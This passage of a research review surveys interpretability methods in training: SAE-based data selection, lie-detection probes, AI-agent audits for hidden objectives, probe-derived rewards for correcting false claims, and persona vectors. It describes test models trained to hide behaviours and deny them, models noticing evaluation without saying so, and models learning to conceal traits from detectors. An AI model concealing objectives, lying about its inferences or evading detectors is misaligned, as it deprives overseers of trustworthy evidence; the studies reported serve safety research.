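The method improved reasoning only slightly. Across three models, it raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.3 to 1.5 points and the share of LiveCodeBench programming problems solved by 0 to 1.5 points. Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on mechanisms spread over many layers, which an SAE at a single layer describes poorly.

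### Choosing a hundred instructions

Swift and Psounis (2026), in *Follow the Features*, tried to choose the 100 most useful examples from large instruction datasets. They ran the data through Gemma 3 12B and its SAE, then scored each feature by

importance = μ × ‖w‖ / H

where μ is the feature's average activation over the dataset, ‖w‖ is the length of its decoder vector, and H measures how much its activation varies when it is active. They took the four most important features, added one at random for diversity, and kept the examples whose last token activated these five most strongly.

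The two competing methods are black-box and use probabilities. GRAPE selects examples close to what the model would already write, and S2L tracks how a small model's loss on each example changes during training. AlpacaEval measures a win rate judged by a language model, and the Leaderboard score combines several standard benchmarks.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: Leaderboard (%) | Qwen3 8B: AlpacaEval (%) | Qwen3 8B: Leaderboard (%) |
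|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 0.00 | 24.13 | 12.00 | 40.80 |
| 100 chosen by GRAPE | 0.28 | 23.85 | 15.60 | 41.10 |
| 100 chosen by S2L | 0.55 | 23.99 | 14.77 | 41.07 |
| 100 chosen by features | 0.95 | 23.70 | 13.66 | 41.17 |
| Full dataset | 0.31 | 26.85 | 12.16 | 42.58 |

On the 300 AlpacaEval questions that Swift and Psounis used, selecting data by features scored 0.40 points above the better competing method for Llama and 1.94 points below it for Qwen, differences of about one answer and six answers. The Leaderboard scores hardly differ between the selection methods. Selecting by features took 6.5 hours on the larger dataset, compared with 14.5 for GRAPE, but there is no clear evidence in these results that it improved quality over the competing methods.

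### Would an ordinary embedding do as well?

All these methods need a way to compare examples, and any embedding provides one. SAERL's developers tested whether the SAE matters by using Qwen's raw activations and gradients instead. With these raw inputs, selection alone reached 50.8%, versus 52.4% with SAE features, and the curriculum alone reached 50.3%, versus 52.5%. The raw versions did about as well as the difficulty labels, so nearly all of SAERL's gain over those labels depends on the SAE.

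Li, Wu and colleagues ran a similar test on toxicity detection. Examples written to fill gaps between clusters of raw activations scored 45.6. Examples written for randomly chosen SAE features scored 50.6, and examples for the missing features scored 62.6. But SynAlign, a method based on embeddings, scored 58.8, much higher than the cluster method.

Raw activations are a weak substitute for a good embedding, because language models learn them to predict text, not to compare documents. Neither test used a model built to produce embeddings. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct answer in *Hierarchical Data Selection via Manifold Coverage and Sparse Feature Coverage*, because they trained an SAE on the output of an ordinary embedding model. They used the SAE to choose a tenth of a dataset of image-and-text instructions. In the scores below, 100 is the result of training on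 all the data.

| How the team chose the examples | Relative performance |
|---|---|
| At random | 95.3 |
| At random within groups found by a dense autoencoder | 97.7 |
| By coverage of SAE features | 101.4 |
| Both autoencoders together | 102.1 |

The dense autoencoder compresses each embedding into a few numbers without making them sparse. Its row can't be compared fairly with the SAE's, because the team chose training examples at random within the dense autoencoder's groups. Still, sparse features helped here, and the SAE wasn't trained on the model's activations.

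Studies on images provide similar evidence. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) trained its SAE on embeddings from CLIP, a general model for images and text. An SAE trained on features from the model being taught performed comparably. *Mind the Tail* (Zhang, Hulkund and colleagues, 2026) also used a general image encoder. A classifier trained on the tenth of a bird dataset that its method selected reached 42.9%, against 39.7% for the best of nine other selection methods. On a car dataset, one of those nine did better by 2.1 points.

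SAERL's curriculum works in much the same way. It uses Qwen3-1.7B's features to describe each problem, although the model being trained is Qwen2.5-Math. Ordering and batching alone reached 52.5%, so almost the full gain was available without using the trained model's activations. Qwen3-1.7B serves as a text encoder, and another encoder could replace it. The choice of encoder matters, since features from a Llama model's SAE gave only 50.4%. Until someone tests SAERL on the output of a good embedding model, with and without an SAE on top, the additional gain from using the trained model's activations remains unknown and could be close to zero.

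### Does anyone need to understand the features?

SAERL computes its clusters and difficulty scores from the feature values, without using the meaning of any feature. The team had a language model describe the clusters only afterwards. One cluster mostly contains problems about limits, while another mixes several kinds of short algebra problems. The clusters agree poorly with DeepMath's topic labels, and Jing and colleagues note that a single feature can respond to different things in different contexts.

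Of the 100 inputs that best predicted difficulty, 97 were SAE features. This is no more than chance would predict, because SAE features also make up 97% of all inputs (960 of 986).

In *Follow the Features*, a more extreme case, the same four features ranked highest for both datasets. Three are described as "possessive 's", "numbers after quotes" and "quotation marks followed by numbers", and the fourth has no description. Swift and Psounis could check only one description against examples, and it didn't fit well. Such features may reflect the format of an example, but nobody would have chosen them as signs of a good instruction.

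To write new examples, however, the language model needs descriptions of the features. When Li, Wu and colleagues replaced a fifth of the descriptions with those of other features, the toxicity score fell from 62.6 to 58.9, about the same as SynAlign's score. Flipping a fifth of the relevance judgements lowered it to 59.7. Two people who checked the judgements agreed that 84–86% of the features marked relevant were relevant. So the descriptions have to be roughly right, but the pipeline can run without a person reading them.

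Like SAEPO, most of these methods may not need the same features to reappear in every SAE. Ghosh and colleagues cite work showing that SAE features span similar spaces in different language models. This similarity could help explain why data written for Llama's missing features also improved Mistral and Qwen models. Qwen2-7B scored 1.6 to 5.1 points higher with Llama's features than with its own.

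### A reasoning gain without a finding about reasoning

SAERL makes models better at mathematics, and its 2.0-point gain on the small model is about as large as FlowTracer's over its strongest competitor. It still counts as feature-level research because it didn't require any discovery about how a model reasons. The curriculum is based on written problems and solutions, not the model's own chains of thought. The selection step uses rollouts, but only to estimate which features training would change. The same calculation would work for translation or law if a program could score the answers.

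SAERL weakens the argument that the largest gains in reasoning should come from studying reasoning, because it builds a better curriculum directly from a general description of the data. The gain is little evidence of whether feature-level research helps people understand models, since the pipeline doesn't depend on what the features mean.

It is unclear how far the gain extends, because Jing and colleagues tested SAERL only on mathematics, with two models of the same family and responses of at most 3,072 tokens. The gain was smaller on the 7B model than on the 1.5B model, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A larger model can also already solve many problems that a small one fails, so a selection made with a 1.5B model may keep problems that a much stronger model learns nothing from.

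## How do probes for honesty and hidden objectives enter training?

SAERL works even if nobody knows what its features mean, whereas safety-property interpretability starts with a researcher naming a property, such as lying, and looking for it inside the model. This work usually produces a warning about one response or an assessment of a whole model, and neither changes the weights. The clearest exception is a method that rewards a model for correcting its own false claims.

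### A current deception probe

In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) compared four lie detectors at the UK AI Security Institute. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, which makes test cases hard to find. If developers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may come to believe this or only learn to recite the sentence. The team surveyed seven families of existing test models and found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly concealed.

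The team therefore made two new sets of lies. For the first, 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters answered trivia questions under system prompts instructing them to be honest or to lie. The team kept only the questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. For the second, they fine-tuned two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models to hide various behaviours, producing 13 test models. One treats the user as a woman. When it translates a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine forms, and its chain of thought gives the user's gender as the reason. When the user asks directly, it replies that it has no information about their gender.

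The detectors differ in what they read:

- The Apollo probe, a linear probe from earlier work, reads the activations at every token of the response and averages the scores.
- The Did-You-Lie probe is new. A program asks the model whether it lied in its last message, and the probe reads the activation at the yes-or-no answer.
- A black-box classifier asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the response and uses the probabilities of the answers.
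- A black-box judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the chain of thought and the response.

The table compares the first three on the Qwen models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

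The judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, 0.17 higher than the better probe. But this comparison favours the judge, because the team verified the hidden beliefs by reading the chain of thought and removed responses whose chain of thought showed no clear sign of them. Where the reasoning is hidden or uninformative, the classifier is the fairer black-box baseline, and the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.15 higher than the classifier.

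Some of the probes' errors came from their thresholds. On the trained lies, both probes had an AUC of 0.75, so they ranked responses about equally well despite their different accuracies. The team had set the thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and the Apollo probe's threshold was a poor fit for the new models. The Apollo probe's developers had earlier reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a mistake in the released code for calibrating the threshold and got 73.2% after correcting it.

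They conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may still help as one tool among several.

### A current audit for hidden objectives

Auditors look for an unwanted objective without knowing in advance what it is. In 2025 Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams of researchers investigate it. Three teams found the objective, but a human team can't repeat such a test once it knows the answer.

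In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the researchers with an AI agent. They trained 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a quiet preference for Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. The agent, which runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model and then makes ten guesses about its trained behaviour. An audit succeeds if any guess is right. The team ran 16 audits for every combination of model and tool.

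The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. In this black-box tool, a second language model writes many openings of raw text and the audited model continues them. Two similar black-box tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%.

The tools that read or change activations all did worse than these three. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For models with the stronger training, they lowered success by three to four points. Steering towards honesty did worst, at 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to investigate the wrong things.

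White-box tools did help solve some cases that the agent rarely solved with chat alone. One document-trained model opposed AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With chat alone, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits. With an SAE, it noticed features related to AI governance, asked about policy and succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 15 with each of two black-box tools, so the SAE still did worse than those tools.

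Natural language autoencoders, the tool behind Vitenko's steering direction, may do better. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using them beat the baselines in auditing a deliberately misaligned model. According to Anthropic, this was a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. The test covered only one model, whereas AuditBench has 56. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

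### Why a warning is not yet a training signal

An audit produces a verdict on the whole model, such as "this model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions". GRPO can't learn from that verdict because it gives every rollout the same score. Somebody has to read it and decide what to change, perhaps the data or one of the rewards, so the audit influences training through a person, as the induction-head findings did.

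A deception probe produces a number for every response, so a pipeline could use that number as a reward without much extra engineering. But at a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the probe's error rates for lies and for honest responses average 35%, so training would often reward the wrong response. Many developers also want to keep the probe as a test, and training on it may make that test unreliable.

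### Features as Rewards

False factual claims are a more promising target, because a strong model with web search can check most of them and supply good labels. Running these checks on every rollout would take too much time and money, so Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes to predict the results (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). Their "features" are what the probes read from activations, whereas SARM's reward model uses entries in an SAE's dictionary. Latent-GRPO also took rewards from activations, but on mathematics problems that a program could already check.

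The team first had Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, write long answers to about 21,000 questions on subjects such as law, medicine and biography. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted about 5 million claims from these answers and checked them on the web. It found 65% supported and 23% unsupported, and it couldn't settle the rest. Gemma then tried to repair the unsupported claims, and Gemini graded its attempts. The team trained four attention probes on these labels. Reinforcement learning then works as follows:

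1. The model answers a question, and a localisation probe marks each stretch of text that makes a checkable claim.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, a program presents the claim to the model in a separate context. The model chooses to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. A frozen copy of the original Gemma processes this passage. A retraction probe or a correction probe reads the copy's activations and estimates the probability that the passage resolves the error.
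5. The program multiplies this probability by two scores that the original Gemma assigns by reading the text:

reward = legibility × relevance × probability that the passage resolves the error

6. Reinforcement learning updates the model. The frozen copy and its probes stay the same.

Multiplying the probe's probability by a legibility score keeps the model from earning a high reward with text that scores well only on the probe. A passage with a probability of 0.8 earns 0.8 if it is clear and relevant (a legibility score of 1), but 0.08 if its legibility score is 0.1.

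Retracting a claim is much easier than correcting it. Before training, 69% of Gemma's retractions withdrew the actual error, while only 15% of its corrections gave the right fact. A model that only maximised its reward might therefore retract everything, so the team added a constraint that pushed the mix towards 60% corrections and 40% retractions.

### Where the 58% reduction comes from

The headline result is a 58% reduction in false claims compared with the original Gemma. It describes a whole system in which the monitoring probes run while the model answers. For each suspicious claim, the model writes 32 passages, and the program inserts the one that the reward probes score highest. The reduction has three parts:

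| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims without any help | 10 |
| Passages placed in the text make the model more careful in the rest of the answer | 35 |
| Passages correct or retract false claims | 13 |
| Total | 58 |

If the original model made 100 false claims, the trained model would make 90 without the probes, and 42 would remain with the full system. A developer who releases only the weights would get just the reduction from 100 to 90.

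Training also contributes to the other two parts by improving the passages. The untrained Gemma achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted passages. The remaining 27 points or so come from training and perhaps partly from choosing among 32 passages.

The trained model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not become more accurate by saying less. With inserted passages, the number fell to 59.1, so greater caution may explain a small part of the 35 points.

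The system can repair only the false claims that its monitoring probes catch, and they caught 56%. Of the claims the probes flagged, 15% were not false. The inserted passages corrected 22% of the false claims caught and properly retracted 36%. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the rest of an answer degenerate.

Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so the evaluation would miss any error that Gemini makes consistently. The team checked samples by hand to reduce this risk.

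### Cost and the black-box substitute

Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search as the reward for the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000. The probes cost about $3,800, or 90 times less per reward.

This comparison leaves out the work of producing the labels that trained the probes. Gemini checked the 5 million claims twice in batches of ten, or about a million requests with web search, and also graded 660,000 repair attempts. For a single training run, that preparation could offset much of the saving. The figure of 90 applies best to a developer who reuses the probes for longer runs or for several models that start from the same Gemma model.

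Comparing the probes with Gemini also doesn't measure how much the probes add, because they imitate Gemini's checks. But the team did compare them with a cheaper black-box method, in which Gemma grades its own passages from 1 to 10 in writing. The untrained model wrote 256 passages for each false claim, and the team used either the probes or the written grades to select one. Selecting with the probes resolved nearly 15 percentage points more of the errors than selecting with the grades. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about its passages that its written grades did not convey.

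That increment applies to selecting finished passages. It is unknown for training, because the team did not train a model on Gemma's own grades. A small text classifier fine-tuned on Gemini's labels would be a stronger substitute for the probes. It would read only the passage and its context, and it might need less computation than the probes, which require a 12-billion-parameter model to process every passage. It is hard to predict how the classifier would compare with the probes, because the result of Kirin's similar comparison depended on how the answers were labelled.

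### Is factual accuracy safety or capability?

*Features as Rewards* uses probes to detect false claims, so it belongs to safety-property interpretability. Its gain may also be a gain in capability, depending on what the model learned.

Across ten general benchmarks, the trained model's average score was within 0.1 points of the original's. MMLU fell by 2.0 points, while GSM8K rose by 0.7 and GPQA by 1.0. The reasoning scores are a weak test, however, because the team's set-up gave the original Gemma 23.3% on MATH, compared with the 83.8% Google reports. It would probably miss many changes in mathematical ability. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini picked the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

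This is close to a pure safety gain by the standard that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed, because the safety measure improved while general capability stayed about the same. But an answer with fewer errors is also more valuable to a lawyer or a doctor, and a developer would pay for that improvement whether or not safety was the aim. It therefore also counts as capability spillover, though of a narrow kind, because the model can now do something better.

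Training improved both retractions and corrections. A correction is more plainly a capability, because it supplies a fact that the first draft got wrong, while a retraction only marks what the reader shouldn't rely on.

Neither has much to do with lying as Cooney and colleagues use the term. The classification probe was trained on Gemini's judgements of whether a claim was true, not on whether Gemma believed it. A model that repeats a common error it believes makes a false claim without lying. Progress on hallucination therefore doesn't show that the same method would make a deceptive model honest.

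### Keeping unwanted traits out during fine-tuning

Two other methods use directions in a model's activations to stop it from picking up a trait while it learns something else. The first uses persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait such as flattery. Given a written description of the trait, a program generates prompts that encourage or discourage it, then computes the vector as the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of responses.

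Steering against the vector suppresses the trait in a finished model. Preventative training instead adds the vector during fine-tuning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the weights then don't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. Suppose the training examples contain good medical advice in a flattering tone. The added vector supplies the flattery, so the model mostly learns the advice. When the developer removes the vector after training, most of the flattery disappears.

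Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that suppressing a trait in the finished model could lower its MMLU score, while preventing the trait during training preserved the score better. The interpretability result protects general ability here instead of raising it. With preventative training, a developer could train on data with an unwanted tone instead of cleaning or discarding it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues also introduced in 2025, removes a direction instead of adding one. Researchers first find directions for unwanted concepts, for example with an SAE. During fine-tuning, a program deletes the part of each activation that lies along such a direction d, which has length 1:

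h' = h − (h·d)d

The model then has to learn the task without using the concept. One test used training examples of insecure code, which can also make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The method reduced those answers about tenfold without making the model worse at the task it was trained on. Performance on that task is a narrower check than a set of general benchmarks.

Both methods have black-box alternatives. A language model can read the training examples and discard or rewrite those that show the trait. In Chen, Arditi and colleagues' tests, persona vectors also flagged harmful examples that such a filter had missed, so the two may work best together. Filtering doesn't help when every example shows the trait, as with the insecure code. In that case, a developer can add an instruction to show the trait to the training prompts, then leave it out after training. This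 technique, called inoculation prompting, relies on much the same idea as preventative training but needs only text, so comparing the two would best show what a persona vector adds.

A method based on directions also needs a usable direction. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure fails for some traits, although a vector from a related fine-tuned model can work instead. It also found that two traits can interfere with each other even when each is easy to steer separately, which could be a problem for developers who want to prevent several at once. These tests steered finished models, so the same difficulties may not arise during training.

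### The dispute over training on detectors

Researchers disagree about whether developers should train on signals like these at all. Prasad and colleagues want cheap supervision for behaviour that no program can check. They propose targeting flattery next, along with wordy code and reasoning. A reward that shortened reasoning would save computation, so methods from research on safety properties could become an alternative to the length penalties developers already use.

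Other researchers want to keep detectors out of training so that they remain valid tests. Penalising a model for setting off a detector can teach it to conceal the property being detected instead of losing it. If the model then passed the test, the developer would not be able to tell whether it had lost the property or was hiding it.

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say it is why they read the reward from a frozen copy of the model. Their results so far support this approach. Gemini, which checked claims independently of the probes, found fewer false ones after training. The reward probes also selected good passages equally well from the trained model's activations and from the original's. But the team trained only one 12-billion-parameter model, for 360 steps, and they accept that further optimisation might change the outcome.

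The evidence also concerns a property that an outsider can verify. If the probes had stopped tracking false claims, the web searches would have revealed it. A hidden objective may leave nothing comparable to look up, so the detector may be the only evidence. The case for training on a probe is therefore strongest where other checks exist and weakest for deception and hidden objectives.

A developer could use some detectors for training and reserve others for testing. This only helps if the reserved detectors are independent of those used in training. Two probes trained on the same labels and the same layer are likely to fail on the same cases. Cooney and colleagues think stronger claims about a detector may require experiments that train test models against it, which would show how much training pressure it withstands without risking a model that people use.

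A developer can also monitor a training run with a detector and have people investigate its alerts. They might then repair a faulty task or remove bad data. These fixes affect training, but the developer never uses the detector's score as a reward.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved towards monitoring and investigation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work, but now favours research likely to help safety within 18 months. One reason is that a model's text may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors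 that read activations directly.

The black-box methods that performed best in *Did you lie?* and *AuditBench* depend on what models write. If chains of thought reveal less, the judge that scored 0.82 should get worse, and probes could start to add to what it detects even if the probes themselves have not improved. Developers would then also lose more if they trained on a detector and made it unreliable as a test.
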